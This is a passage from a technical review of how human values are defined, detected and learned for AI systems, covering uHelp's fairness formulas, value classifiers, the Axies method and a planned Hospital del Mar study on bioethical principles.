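Their worked example doesn't expose the problem either, because it assumes a score of 0.5 for p₁, which leads to an overall alignment of 0.475, instead of calculating the score from requests and offers. With a maximum ratio of 5, the printed formula gives 0.5 to a community that makes three requests for every offer. With the ratio inverted to correct it, that community would score −0.67 on p₁ and about −0.11 overall, but neither overall score looks wrong by itself.

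Inverting the ratio leaves some smaller problems. The printed ratio divides by the number of offers, so it is undefined for members who ask for help but never offer any, the kind of person the single parents complained about. The inverted ratio is undefined for members who offer help but never ask for it.

Small differences in wording can also change what a definition requires. The paper describes fairness as not requesting more than one offers, but its example of a property requires offers to outnumber requests. A member with three requests and three offers satisfies the description but fails the example, so an engineer could implement either sentence faithfully and get different results.

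These conditions are illustrations in a research paper, and nothing in it suggests that the app enforces them. Testing the definition on two imaginary members would also have caught the reversed ratio in about a minute. But a team with hundreds of definitions would have to test each one, and somebody would have to know which member should score higher in every test. Anyone can tell for p₁, but the team would need to ask a doctor again for a definition of patient autonomy.

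The risk of errors like this is one of the older arguments for automating the work. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) describes a view then gaining ground among AI safety researchers, that human values are complex and often contradict each other, so an AI system should infer them instead of having its designers program them in. The system would start out uncertain about what people value and learn by observing their behaviour, which should reduce the risk of a misspecified goal. A program with a hand-written p₁ has no such uncertainty built in, and will apply a reversed inequality just as it would a correct one. Learning has its own errors, though, as Osman and d'Inverno point out, and they may be harder to find than an inverted ratio.

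### Definitions go out of date

A definition can also be right when an engineer writes it and wrong a few years later. In value-sensitive design, designers work out stakeholders' values and build a technology to respect them. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, observed that work on this approach had paid little attention to the possibility that those values may change while people are adopting and using the technology.

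TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the internet as an example of a technology whose users' values changed. The internet's designers built it to store information forever, but many people would now like some of theirs forgotten. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van der Weij, Steinert et al., 2023) gives a similar example from energy technology, where sustainability became a core design value only with the energy transition. An engineer who had defined every relevant value before then would have left it out.

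Osman and d'Inverno list five kinds of value change from van de Poel's work and argue that a value taxonomy can accommodate all of them. Some take much more work to accommodate than others, as hypothetical uHelp cases show.

| What changes | Example | Work needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new value emerges | Members start to care about privacy | A new taxonomy, from the label down to the conditions |
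| A value becomes relevant, or stops being relevant | A community that ignored fairness begins to argue about it | New importances, plus conditions if that branch has none |
| A value's importance changes | Members now care more about speed than fairness | New importances only |
| People conceive of the value differently | Fairness comes to mean an even workload instead of give and take | A new concept and a new condition, unless another community has them |
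| People specify the value differently | Members still want give and take, but want to count offers instead of completed tasks | A new condition |

Users can handle a change in importance themselves, and a program can spread the new numbers through the taxonomy. Most other changes may require the engineers again. Somebody also has to notice the change, since an outdated condition keeps returning scores as before. Tzeng and Dignum warn that a concrete definition may become outdated as society and people's experiences change.

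Maintenance also limits how many definitions a team can keep up to date. Suppose a team can write or revise 20 definitions a year, and each lasts three years before it needs revision. Once the team has 60 definitions, revising them takes all its time, leaving none to write new ones. The team could maintain more by hiring people or writing definitions that last longer.

How serious this is depends on how quickly meanings change, about which there is some disagreement. Schwartz treats the basic values and their structure as stable, but says people and groups differ in the priority they give to each value. If change over time also affects only priorities, the row of the table that requires the least work would be the most common one. Osman and d'Inverno accept that taxonomies don't change often, but say that new communities have brought new meanings. The two positions are partly compatible,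 because Schwartz describes values as general as benevolence, and p₁ could go out of date without any change at that level. None of them estimates how long a definition as specific as p₁ lasts.

### How large the bottleneck is

The argument that writing value definitions by hand is a bottleneck is based on experience and the reasoning above, not on measurement. Osman and d'Inverno draw on their work with uHelp's users, the doctors and firefighters, but they don't report how many hours or workshops a definition took, or how many definitions they had to abandon. Osman's 2025 paper and *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* don't give these figures either. The latter suggests that automation could avoid "lengthy discussions among stakeholders and redesign operations", but doesn't specify how long the discussions take.

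So it's hard to say which part of the work takes the most time. If it's the meetings, a tool that drafts conditions won't save much, and a team might do better to infer people's values from their behaviour. If it's writing and checking the conditions, a drafting tool could help a great deal even if every community still had to meet. It would help to record the hours separately for users and engineers, and to count how many new conditions each additional community needs, since the argument about reuse depends on that number.

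Automated methods also require human work, which a fair comparison with hand-written definitions would have to count. Someone has to label the examples or compare the options from which a program learns, and the method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from a list of value labels that somebody has identified. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes implementations of value learning as scarce, so there is little to compare with yet.

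### The case for writing definitions by hand

Some researchers would define values by hand even if they could automate the work. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* proposes that a human team decide which values matter and turn each one into a permanent goal for the agents, such as keeping workloads even. The agents then negotiate norms that serve those goals. The paper argues that people keep much more control if the designer alone is responsible for what the values mean than if the agents work it out.

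When an agent learns from a large database of approved and disapproved actions, the goal behind each action remains implicit, and even the agent's designer may not know it. That could be disastrous in a high-stakes setting, because nobody can tell what the agent will pursue in a case the database doesn't cover. Labelling the examples is also difficult, since one action can serve several values to different degrees and go against others.

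When a team writes a value definition by hand, a patient or a court has someone responsible to ask for the reasons behind it. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* suggests that having the designer define values may matter for legal accountability, but says this needs more study. It also says the choice of goals will probably be the most controversial decision in its approach.

The proposal saves labour elsewhere. If the meaning of fairness changes, the designer rewrites one goal and the agents renegotiate all the norms that depend on it. For a system with few values, that may be enough automation. Hospital del Mar looks like a reasonable candidate, with seven values and doctors who could readily explain how they understood and ranked them. People who have to justify their decisions at work plausibly get practice at this, though three doctors at one hospital are weak evidence about professions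 in general.

The strongest practical advantage of a hand-written definition is that people can read it. Finding the error in p₁ takes one line of arithmetic, whereas a learned function with thousands of parameters can't be checked this way. Still, p₁ appeared in a published paper, open to inspection, with the error in it. Inspection works much better when the people who hold the value can follow the definition. If the engineers had shown the single parents p₁ in plain words, "a member passes by asking for more help than they offer", the parents would probably have objected at once.

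## Finding out which values matter in a setting

People have to find out which values need a definition before they write any. They can start from a fixed list of values, or start with an empty list and add the values that come up in the setting.

Two fixed lists from psychology are common. Schwartz's original list has ten values, and a refined version has 19, splitting security into personal and societal security, for example. Moral Foundations Theory proposes a smaller set of moral concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

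A fixed list of values lets researchers compare communities under the same headings. Tens of thousands of texts have also been labelled with the values on Schwartz's list, so an engineer can train a program to recognise those values without labelling anything first.

An open list should fit the setting better, and it can include values that nobody anticipated. In *What values should an agent align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) give the example of a region planning its move to green energy. They expect residents to find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction, and policymakers to learn more from that choice.

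### Recognising listed values in text

A program that assigns listed values to arguments, posts or reviews is called a *classifier*. Engineers usually build one like this:

1. People read a sample of texts and mark which of the listed values each text appeals to.
2. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content, and a final layer converts those numbers into one probability per value.
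3. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match people's marks as closely as possible.
4. A cut-off turns each probability into a yes or no, so a text can get several values or none.

The value behind an argument is often implicit. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument for banning human cloning on the grounds that many identical people would cause trouble. The argument is labelled "Security: societal" because it is about disorder, though the word "security" never appears in it.

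One well-documented test is ValueEval'24, a competition in which teams tried to detect the 19 refined Schwartz values in single sentences. The corpus has about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half express none of these values, and only 6% express more than one.

Researchers score these classifiers by F1, which combines the share of their labels that are right with the share of true cases they find. A classifier scores 0.33 if a third of its labels are right and it finds a third of the true cases. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the values, so humility, though much rarer, counts as much as societal security.

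The best official English entry scored about 0.28. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) raised this to 0.332 by combining the votes of several classifiers. Most of the gain came from replacing the usual cut-off of 0.5, which misses many rare values. A better cut-off raised the score of a single standard model from 0.282 to 0.315. Detecting whether a sentence expresses any value at all is much easier, with an F1 of about 0.73.

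In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) found that classifiers can learn Schwartz's broader categories, but filtering sentences by these categories first does not reliably improve the detection of specific values.

Large language models given only definitions of the values did worse on this corpus than a much smaller trained model. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave three open models of up to 123 billion parameters a description of each value and no labelled examples. The best score was 0.241, against 0.314 for a trained model with 184 million parameters. They call the language models' scores a lower bound, since examples or better prompts might raise them, and none of the three models is recent.

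Scores are higher on whole arguments. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) presents 9,324 arguments, each with a conclusion, a premise and a stance for or against the conclusion. Three crowdworkers checked each argument for 54 values, which fall into 20 categories. The winner of the 2023 competition on this data scored 0.56.

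EAVIT, Zhu and colleagues' system, reaches 0.69 by dividing the work between two models. A small trained model labels each argument five times, and EAVIT accepts the values that appear in nearly all five runs and drops those that rarely appear. A larger model, GPT-4o, then decides the uncertain values, on average 3.3 of the 20, using a prompt that needs to include only their definitions. When Zhu and colleagues instead put all 20 definitions into one prompt, the model tended to pick values from the beginning and end of the list.

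| Data | Classifier | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences (ValueEval'24) | Large language model without examples | 0.241 |
| | Best English competition entry | 0.28 |
| | Several trained models voting | 0.332 |
| Whole arguments (Touché23) | GPT-4o with all definitions at once | 0.52 |
| | Competition winner | 0.56 |
| | GPT-4o reasoning about one value at a time | 0.58 |
| | EAVIT | 0.69 |

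The two halves of the table aren't comparable, because the texts and labels differ. But the value behind an argument is probably easier to spot than the value behind a sentence from a news report, because somebody who writes an argument is trying to give a reason.

### How far a classifier gets an engineer

To find out what a community cares about, an engineer needs to know which values come up often, and can tolerate some wrong labels on individual messages. If the errors were random, many would cancel out over thousands of messages.

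Unfortunately, these classifiers are biased towards some values. In the May 2026 study by Yeste and Rosso, no system scored above 0.18 for humility, self-direction of thought or interpersonal conformity. A classifier could easily miss a value that matters to a small part of a community. Adding short explanations of the values to the input improved the average score of every model tested, but it also biased predictions towards the values explained. In one document, explanations of societal security corrected the label on a minister's remark about immigration but also caused the classifier to wrongly add the same label to a commissioner's remark.

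A classifier may also work less well on a new kind of text. Of the 5,393 training arguments in Touché23, 4,576 come from crowdworkers writing about just 46 controversial claims, and messages asking to borrow chairs look very different. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues set aside 459 arguments from other sources, including a collection of Islamic religious texts and *The New York Times*, to test whether a classifier still works on text unlike its training data.

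Yeste and Rosso did not test their classifiers on another corpus. They warn that part of their trained models' advantage comes from adapting to this corpus, and explain that a clean test is hard because labels in different datasets don't match one to one. They also cite work on the MoVa benchmark, which found that carefully designed prompts for language models can transfer across domains and lists of values. That is encouraging, but an engineer should still label a few hundred of the community's own messages and measure the score on those before relying on it.

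Even a perfect classifier would have been of limited use for uHelp. In Touché23, the value "be just" belongs to the category "Universalism: concern". Arguments with this label include one that economic sanctions treat citizens fairly and another that torturing everyone accused of rape would harm innocent people. Both uHelp communities' concerns about fairness would probably get the same label, so the engineer wouldn't see that the concerns differ.

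### Building a list from what people write

In *Axies*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for building an open list of values from a collection of opinions about one topic. They used two collections from public consultations in the Netherlands, where participants chose between policy options and could explain their choices. One had 59,461 opinions on lifting Covid-19 restrictions, and the other had 3,221 on a municipality's energy policy. Six annotators in two groups of three made a list for each topic. Their 2022 paper compares the results with Schwartz's ten values.

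There are too many opinions (59,461) for annotators to read them all, so a program chooses which ones each annotator sees. A language model turns each opinion into 768 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lie close together. The program then shows the opinion farthest from those the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has already written down. An annotator who has just added "mental health" after reading about loneliness will therefore tend to see an opinion about something else next.

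Each annotator works alone. After each opinion, the annotator can add a value with a name and keywords, or change an existing one. The program suggests five words similar to the name as keywords. The annotator can also ask for opinions close to a value that still seems vague, and stops when new opinions no longer lead to changes.

The three annotators pool their lists, and the program shows them the two most similar values. Whoever wrote each value explains it, consulting the original opinions if necessary. The group then merges the two values, rewrites them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged, and the program shows the next pair. Finally, the annotators check each value against Schwartz's criteria for what a value is, except the one that requires values to hold across situations, and add a sentence explaining what it means to hold that value.

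People working alone took a little over an hour each and produced 11 to 13 values on average. The joint stage took 105 to 120 minutes. In total, each list took about nine person-hours. There is no comparable figure for uHelp.

The language processing only selects the text people read and suggests keywords, while people name every value. It may save them a lot of reading, but Liscio and colleagues have not compared the method with a version without language processing, so nobody knows how much reading it saves.

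### What the evaluation of Axies found

Two graduate students with a background in technology policy rated how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They didn't know which list a value came from. For Covid policy, they rated the Covid values well above Schwartz's values and the energy values, and for energy policy, they rated the energy values well above the other two lists.

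Another 72 crowdworkers rated how clear the values were and used the lists to label 100 opinions on each topic. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the Covid ones. "Distrust", from an energy list, was rated the least clear. But the crowdworkers applied the Axies values more often than Schwartz's, and agreed with each other more when applying them. Agreement was low for every list and poor for Schwartz's, where only two values reached a fair level.

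Annotator training seems to matter a lot here. *Value Imprint* also used a fixed list, but its five annotators held several rounds of discussion before they started. Their agreement score on 200 shared items was then 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers' trouble with Schwartz's headings may therefore have been due as much to inexperience as to the headings.

The two groups' lists for the same topic were similar but not identical. For Covid, one group had "economic prosperity" and the other "economic security". For energy, one group wrote "fairness", while the other split much the same concern into "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". That split is useful to an engineer because it shows some of what residents mean by fairness.

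Liscio and colleagues conclude that no value was exclusive to one group's list, but their test is lenient. It treats two values as counterparts if crowdworkers assigned both to at least one opinion, and with only 100 opinions per topic, a single shared opinion could be a coincidence. The annotators were also all highly educated, aged 20 to 35, living in the Netherlands and doing research related to values, so a group of nurses, for example, might have come up with a different list.

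Some entries, such as "feasibility" and "inevitability", look more like beliefs about what is possible than goals that anyone pursues. Someone has to remove unsuitable entries from an open list, which Schwartz had already done for his.

Axies gives up generality to get a list of values that fits one topic. Wilson and colleagues (2018) also avoided starting from an expert's list, but their aim, as Liscio and colleagues point out, was a list for use anywhere. They used a crowd-powered algorithm to arrange values into a hierarchy, with general values above more specific ones. Their work built on that of Boyd and colleagues, who had found that values learned from people's own writing, such as Facebook posts, covered real behaviour better than values from questionnaires like Schwartz's.

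This kind of hierarchy resembles the upper part of Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, and a new community could borrow headings from it. But the uHelp developers could not have learned from it which branch the single parents cared about, so they would still have had to ask them.

For a system with one well-defined community, the open list looks like the better starting point, and it takes about nine person-hours. A fixed list is then useful as a checklist, since an annotator who sees "tradition" on it may realise that a whole group of members has been silent. Researchers who want to compare many communities need the fixed list from the start.

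### Why people may have to take part

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) argues that computation alone can't identify people's values. Asking people directly often produces incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match how they live. Watching them isn't enough either, because values are mostly implicit in what people do and say. Many people can express a value only in a concrete situation, and some values emerge only as people think and talk.

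They therefore want programs to prompt people to reflect and to discuss values with others. In their example, Amber takes part in an online debate about Covid rules, and a program estimates that her priorities are far from the group's. The list of values may be missing something she cares about, the program may have misread her behaviour, or she may not think she differs from the group. Her software agent asks her why she voted for a proposal, shows her the values it found in her arguments, and helps her get the list changed if something is missing.

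By this standard Axies falls short too. The citizens only supplied text, and a small group of experts decided which values it contained.

The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that values are hard to see in text and behaviour. How hard depends on how good the reader is, so a better language model could make this claim less true. The second is that people form some of their values by reflecting on them. If so, no reader, however good, can find those values before that reflection, because they don't exist yet.

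### Extracting values with language models

Language models have since made open lists easy to produce. *Values in the Wild* is a large example, and other studies show how researchers set up the extraction of values.

*VAL-Bench* (2025) prompts GPT-4.1 for up to five values, separating primary values, which are stated in the text, from secondary ones, which the model has to infer from phrasing or framing. The prompt also asks for morally bad values, such as racism, which a list of things people approve of would leave out. The prompt in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) includes a whole conversation and lets the model reason about the values for two or three sentences, without a list to choose from.

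Open extraction produces many near-duplicates that have to be grouped. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) extracted values from the reasons that people and language models gave for their moral judgements. It converted each value into numbers, as Axies does with opinions, and used a program to cluster values whose numbers were close. This produced 60 clusters, and four of five annotators proposed the same final taxonomy. The two Axies groups agreed less closely, but each started from an empty list.

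The extraction for those 60 groups used a model from *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) that generates values, rights and duties for a described situation. In one check of the model's accuracy, three annotators judged whether each of its 698 suggestions for 100 situations was relevant. Pairs of annotators agreed 90% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.073, where 0 means no better than chance.

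Both figures can be true if almost every answer was the same. Kappa is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With P at 0.903 and κ at 0.073, Pₑ must be about 0.895. If annotators could answer only yes or no, about 94% of their answers must have been the same one, presumably "relevant". The annotators accepted nearly everything, and when one of them did object, the others rarely objected to the same item.

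It's easy to agree that "safety" is relevant to a situation after a program has suggested it. Such approval is decent evidence that the suggestions aren't nonsense, but little evidence that the list is complete or that the people in the situation would have named those values themselves.

These methods have weakened the claim that values are hard to see in text, since a prompt can ask for implicit values directly and the answers are mostly plausible. The claim about reflection holds up better. The single parents in Barcelona worked out what they meant by fairness in a discussion. An extraction prompt run over uHelp's messages before that discussion would have found requests for babysitters and chairs, and perhaps "helpfulness" and "community". It might have found fairness if members had already complained in writing.

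Language models can also help people reflect, a use closer to the 2023 proposal. *AI and My Values* (2026) examines how users perceive language models' ability to extract their values from casual conversation. The study includes a question about what a person does in relation to family, friends and health, as an indirect way to gauge how much they value each. This at least gives people a reason to think about what they value before a program infers it.

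*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* describes the *moral graph*, a method whose main step is reflection. People reason about where a value applies and which values are wiser than others in a given context. Each value becomes a node, and an arrow joins two nodes when people broadly agree that one value is wiser than the other. An algorithm such as PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages by their links, then determines which values should apply in each context.

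Researchers could test the 2023 argument directly by giving a community its extracted list of values, letting members discuss it, and counting how many values they add, drop or rename. If members changed almost nothing, an engineer could skip the meetings for most projects. The uHelp community would probably have changed a good deal of its list.

### Why a program still can't use the list

Whichever method people choose, they end up with labels for values, sometimes with a short description. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, notes that people too often describe values in vague language, which leaves developers to interpret them.

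Axies gives more detail than most methods. One entry in a Covid list reads:

- **Name:** mental health
- **Keywords:** loneliness, quality of life, stress
- **Defining goal:** "The strive towards protecting and improving one's emotional and psychological well-being"

When someone writes that loneliness kills more people than the virus, a reader can see at once why they want nursing homes to allow visitors again. The only number an agent advising on that decision can get from this entry is its similarity to a given text. Axies already uses this similarity to find related opinions, but it mostly measures whether a text is about mental health. A text that argues for keeping visitors out despite the loneliness would probably score high too.

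To score each option for mental health, an engineer could start from the keywords and measure loneliness and stress among residents. In a made-up nursing home, visits help with one and worsen the other, because residents worry about infection:

| Residents who report | Without visitors | With visitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | 60% | 40% |
| Stress | 20% | 35% |

If both count equally, the total falls from 80 to 75 and visits are good for mental health, but if stress counts double, the total rises from 100 to 110 and visits are bad for it. The entry gives no weights for the two and doesn't specify whether the stress of staff and relatives also counts. A language model could draft a formula from the description, but the formula would depend on the same choices. The remaining keyword, quality of life, has no measure yet.

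## Learning a value's meaning from expert judgements

The "mental health" entry had no weights for loneliness and stress. An engineer can show people cases and ask whether each one serves the value, instead of asking them for weights. A program then looks for a formula that gives the same answers. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues plan to do this at Hospital del Mar for beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

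The researchers first tried to write the definitions by hand, in long discussions with three of the hospital's doctors over several months in 2023 and 2024. The discussions produced a list of relevant facts about patients and the general shape of an equation for beneficence and non-maleficence. But working out the exact functions took too long, and the result would have reflected only three people's views. The new plan relies on the assumption that doctors find it easier to judge a concrete case than to define a principle, which seems likely, though the study doesn't test it.

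### What goes into a case

A case consists of a patient's state, an action and the change in state that follows. *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes a real case involving a very frail 73-year-old who had no social support and less than six months to live. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to provide comfort, though the doctors did not consider the treatment useful. Those who recorded the case marked autonomy and beneficence as promoted, and non-maleficence and justice as demoted.

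The planned study describes a patient's state by 13 criteria:

| Area | Criteria |
| --- | --- |
| Background | Age, social support, advance directives (wishes about treatment stated beforehand) |
| Illness | Complex chronic disease, advanced disease needing palliative care, expected survival, frailty, clinical risk group |
| Abilities | Basic daily activities, complex activities such as shopping, cognitive deterioration |
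| Distress | Emotional distress, pain and physical discomfort |

The criteria are general so that they apply to any diagnosis. Most have only a few levels, and expected survival has just two, under and over 12 months. Extending a patient's life from two months to ten therefore changes nothing in the record, so no formula built on these criteria could count it as a benefit.

### What the formulas can look like

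Beneficence and non-maleficence depend on an action's consequences. If cᵢ is a criterion before the action and cᵢ′ the same criterion afterwards, the general form is

alignment = G(Σ gᵢ(cᵢ, cᵢ′))

where each gᵢ scores the change in one criterion and G turns the total into an alignment score. The simplest version subtracts the new number from the old one for every criterion and adds up the results. This works only if a lower number is always better. That holds for discomfort, but a patient who regains the ability to wash and eat alone gets a higher score for daily activities, so an engineer would have to reverse that scale. The scales also need to be comparable, since complex activities run from 0 to 8 and emotional distress is just yes or no.

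The catheter case shows that beneficence and non-maleficence can't share one formula, because the same change promoted one and demoted the other. One solution would be to count only improvements towards beneficence and only deteriorations towards non-maleficence.

Autonomy depends on whether the action respects certain moral norms, whatever its consequences. The doctors identified three:

- The patient must know what having or refusing a treatment would mean, unless they prefer not to know.
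- The medical team must respect the patient's wishes about treatment.
- Nobody may coerce or persuade the patient to accept or reject a treatment.

A program would struggle to check these from consent forms and conversations, so the medical team reports 1 or 0 for each variable. But the three variables don't quite match the norms. They record whether the patient understood the instructions, knew about each treatment and its consequences, and decided without pressure, but none directly records whether the team then did what the patient wanted. A doctor who explained everything, applied no pressure and then ignored the patient's refusal could still satisfy a formula built from these variables.

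Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the three variables, which would let good information partly make up for coercion. Multiplying the variables instead gives zero whenever the team breaks any norm. Cases that break exactly one norm would show whether the sum or the product is closer to the doctors' view. Three yes-or-no variables combine in only eight ways, so a table of the doctors' usual mark for each combination might work just as well as a formula.

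The study has no variables for justice. Judging whether a treatment is just requires comparing it with what similar patients received, and a description of one patient doesn't include that information. The participants will still mark justice in every case, in the hope that their answers reveal some norms for a later study.

### The planned study

The study has five steps:

1. Five medical professionals review 75 real cases, 15 each. They pick out those in which an action might promote one value and demote another, and note which criteria matter.
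2. The researchers vary these criteria to create about 150 realistic synthetic cases.
3. Ten doctors and nurses predict how the action would change each patient's state. Each of them gets 15 cases, including the diagnosis.
4. The same ten people mark each value as promoted, demoted or not affected, or answer "don't know". Each gets 45 cases that they did not see in step 3, so three people mark every case.
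5. A program searches for the formula that best reproduces the marks for each value.

These numbers are plans, and the paper reports no results. Osman still described the study as ongoing in 2025.

Keeping steps 3 and 4 apart makes it easier to tell why experts disagree. Two doctors may disagree about an operation because they expect different outcomes or because they understand beneficence differently. In step 4 both see the same outcome, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the value.

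Step 4 omits the diagnosis because the researchers and the doctors working with them believe it doesn't affect whether an action promotes a value. They hope that including many diagnoses will help test this belief, but participants can't respond directly to a diagnosis they can't see. A better test would show the diagnosis to half of the participants and compare the two groups' marks.

### Searching for a formula

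A formula for beneficence can use the values of all 13 criteria before and after the action, which makes 26 variables. It can also include whole numbers, and it combines these terms using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Even without whole numbers, there are 26⁴ × 4³, or about 29 million, ways to write a formula with three operations.

An evolutionary search doesn't try them all. It gradually improves a set of random formulas, much as Montes and Sierra's genetic algorithm does with tax rates. The score of a formula *f* is

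score(f) = Aff(f) − λ · Comp(f)

where Aff(f) measures how well the formula fits the marks, Comp(f) counts its operations, and λ sets the penalty for each operation. The penalty favours short formulas, which are easier to read and less likely to fit accidents in the data.

The published version needs two corrections. First, it includes the doctors' mark (1 for promoted, 0 for not affected, −1 for demoted) among the variables that a formula may use. A formula that simply repeats the mark has no errors and no operations, so it would always score best, but it would be useless for a new patient. Second, the paper suggests measuring fit by mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the formula's result and the mark. A better formula has a lower error, so the search would have to maximise the negative of the error.

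The four operators are also poorly suited to some ideas doctors might have. For example, counting only improvements is easiest with a "maximum" operator, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Why the choice of cases matters

Suppose that beneficence depended only on the change in comfort, *c*, and the change in independence, *d*, with positive numbers for improvements. Doctors have marked four invented cases and are about to see a fifth:

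| Change in (c, d) | Doctors' mark | c + d | c + 2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | Promoted | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | Demoted | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −3) | Demoted | −2 | −5 |
| (0, 1) | Promoted | 1 | 2 |
| (3, −2) | None yet | 1 | −1 |

If a positive result means promoted and a negative result means demoted, both formulas reproduce the first four marks. So does c + w·d for any weight *w* above 1/3. Comfort and independence conflict only in the case (1, −3), and its mark requires only that 1 − 3w be negative.

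Both formulas fit equally well, so the penalty for operations favours c + d, which has one operation, over c + 2d, which has two. The program would then treat comfort and independence as equally important, although no doctor said they were.

The fifth case distinguishes between the formulas. Its result is 3 − 2w, which is positive if *w* is below 1.5 and negative if above. If the doctors mark it as demoted, c + d is wrong and c + 2d is still possible. In general, a case in which comfort improves by *a* and independence falls by *b* tests whether *w* is above or below a/b. A case in which both improve does not help determine *w*, however many doctors mark it. An engineer should therefore look for cases in which the criteria move in opposite directions, and choose amounts for which a/b falls inside the range of weights still possible.

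The hospital study selects cases in which *values* conflict, rather than criteria within a single value. For example, a treatment that improves comfort and independence against the patient's wishes sets beneficence against autonomy, but it doesn't help to weigh comfort against independence within beneficence. Some of the synthetic cases will probably contain such trade-offs, since the researchers create them by varying the criteria, but it would be safer to check before asking anyone to mark them.

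The measure of fit can also lead the program to select the wrong formula, even when the cases are well chosen. Suppose the doctors do mark the fifth case as demoted, and the program compares each formula's raw result with the marks. The mean absolute error is then 0.8 for c + d and 1.2 for c + 2d, so the program selects c + d, which gets a case wrong. The error for c + 2d is higher mainly because it returns −5 where the mark is −1, even though both mean "demoted". If the program compares only the signs, the errors become 0.4 and 0, and it selects c + 2d as long as λ is below 0.4.

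### From judgements to a clinical protocol

Hospital del Mar has more than 1,600 protocols, which tell staff what to do in particular situations. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Bioethical Protocol Recommender, a three-step algorithm for designing such protocols.

The algorithm learns what clinicians mean by a value from cases that already have an alignment score between −1 and 1 for each value. It uses regression to fit a function to these cases, and the function estimates how well an action will serve a value for a patient in a given state. The regression method depends on the data, so the function may not be a short formula that a doctor can read.

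This step combines what an outcome is worth with how likely it is, so the examples need to contain outcomes in realistic proportions. Suppose an operation promotes beneficence for 90% of patients in some state and demotes it for the other 10%. Its expected alignment is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If somebody selected the examples for being difficult, and half of them are failures, the program will learn 0 instead. Synthetic cases chosen for their conflicts could easily have this problem.

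**Scoring the possible actions.** For each patient the algorithm finds the *Pareto front*, the set of actions that no other action beats. One action beats another if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. Here are some invented scores for a patient near the end of life:

| Action | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Autonomy | Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
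| Catheter for comfort | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Comfort care only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| More blood tests | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Comfort care is better than more blood tests on every value, so the algorithm drops the tests and lets the user choose among the other three actions. This avoids ranking the four values in advance, which fits the ethical theory behind them, since that theory gives none of them general priority.

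**Building the protocol.** For every possible patient state, the algorithm makes one action from the Pareto front obligatory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the resulting protocol as aligned with all four values by construction. That is too strong, because a protocol could make intensive care obligatory for the patient in the table. Intensive care is on the front because it has the highest score for beneficence, but it demotes the other three values. Permitting every action on the front would at least leave the decision to the doctor and the patient.

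A protocol with a separate rule for every state would also be enormous. The 13 criteria in the hospital study can combine in 3,888,000 ways. Many of those combinations are impossible, but the rest are still too many to review one at a time.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report no dataset, experiment or score for the recommender, so none of its three steps has a published test on real annotations. They plan to study the recommender's effects on the hospital's protocols. The published evidence that doctors can mark cases this way is the small collection in the earlier paper, which describes only the catheter case in detail.

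VALAWAI, the EU-funded project that supports this work, also has a software demonstration. *Medical Protocols* describes the aim as a tool that recommends actions from among those a doctor is considering and explains why. *Patient Treatment UI* displays a score from −1 to 1 for each of the four values, but it runs on simulated patients and is not for clinical use. VALAWAI's *C2* includes a component that calculates justice, the value for which the study design found no variables.

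### Tagging clinical choices by the same four values

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, also use these four values but estimate how people and language models prioritise them. They use 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. Tags show whether each option promotes, violates or is neutral towards each value. In one psychiatric emergency, for example, holding the patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and non-maleficence and violates autonomy and justice.

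The language model GPT-5.2 wrote the cases and drafted the tags. Physicians then reviewed both and revised the tags in 18 of the 50 cases. A panel of 25 physicians chose between the options without seeing any tags.

To estimate priorities, a program counts "promotes" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1, and subtracts one option's tags from the other's. It then looks for the four weights that best predict the choices:

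log-odds of choosing the first option = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

Here Δ_A is the difference for autonomy, and the other terms are defined the same way. After conversion to shares that add up to 100%, autonomy received 43.7% of the physician panel's total priority.

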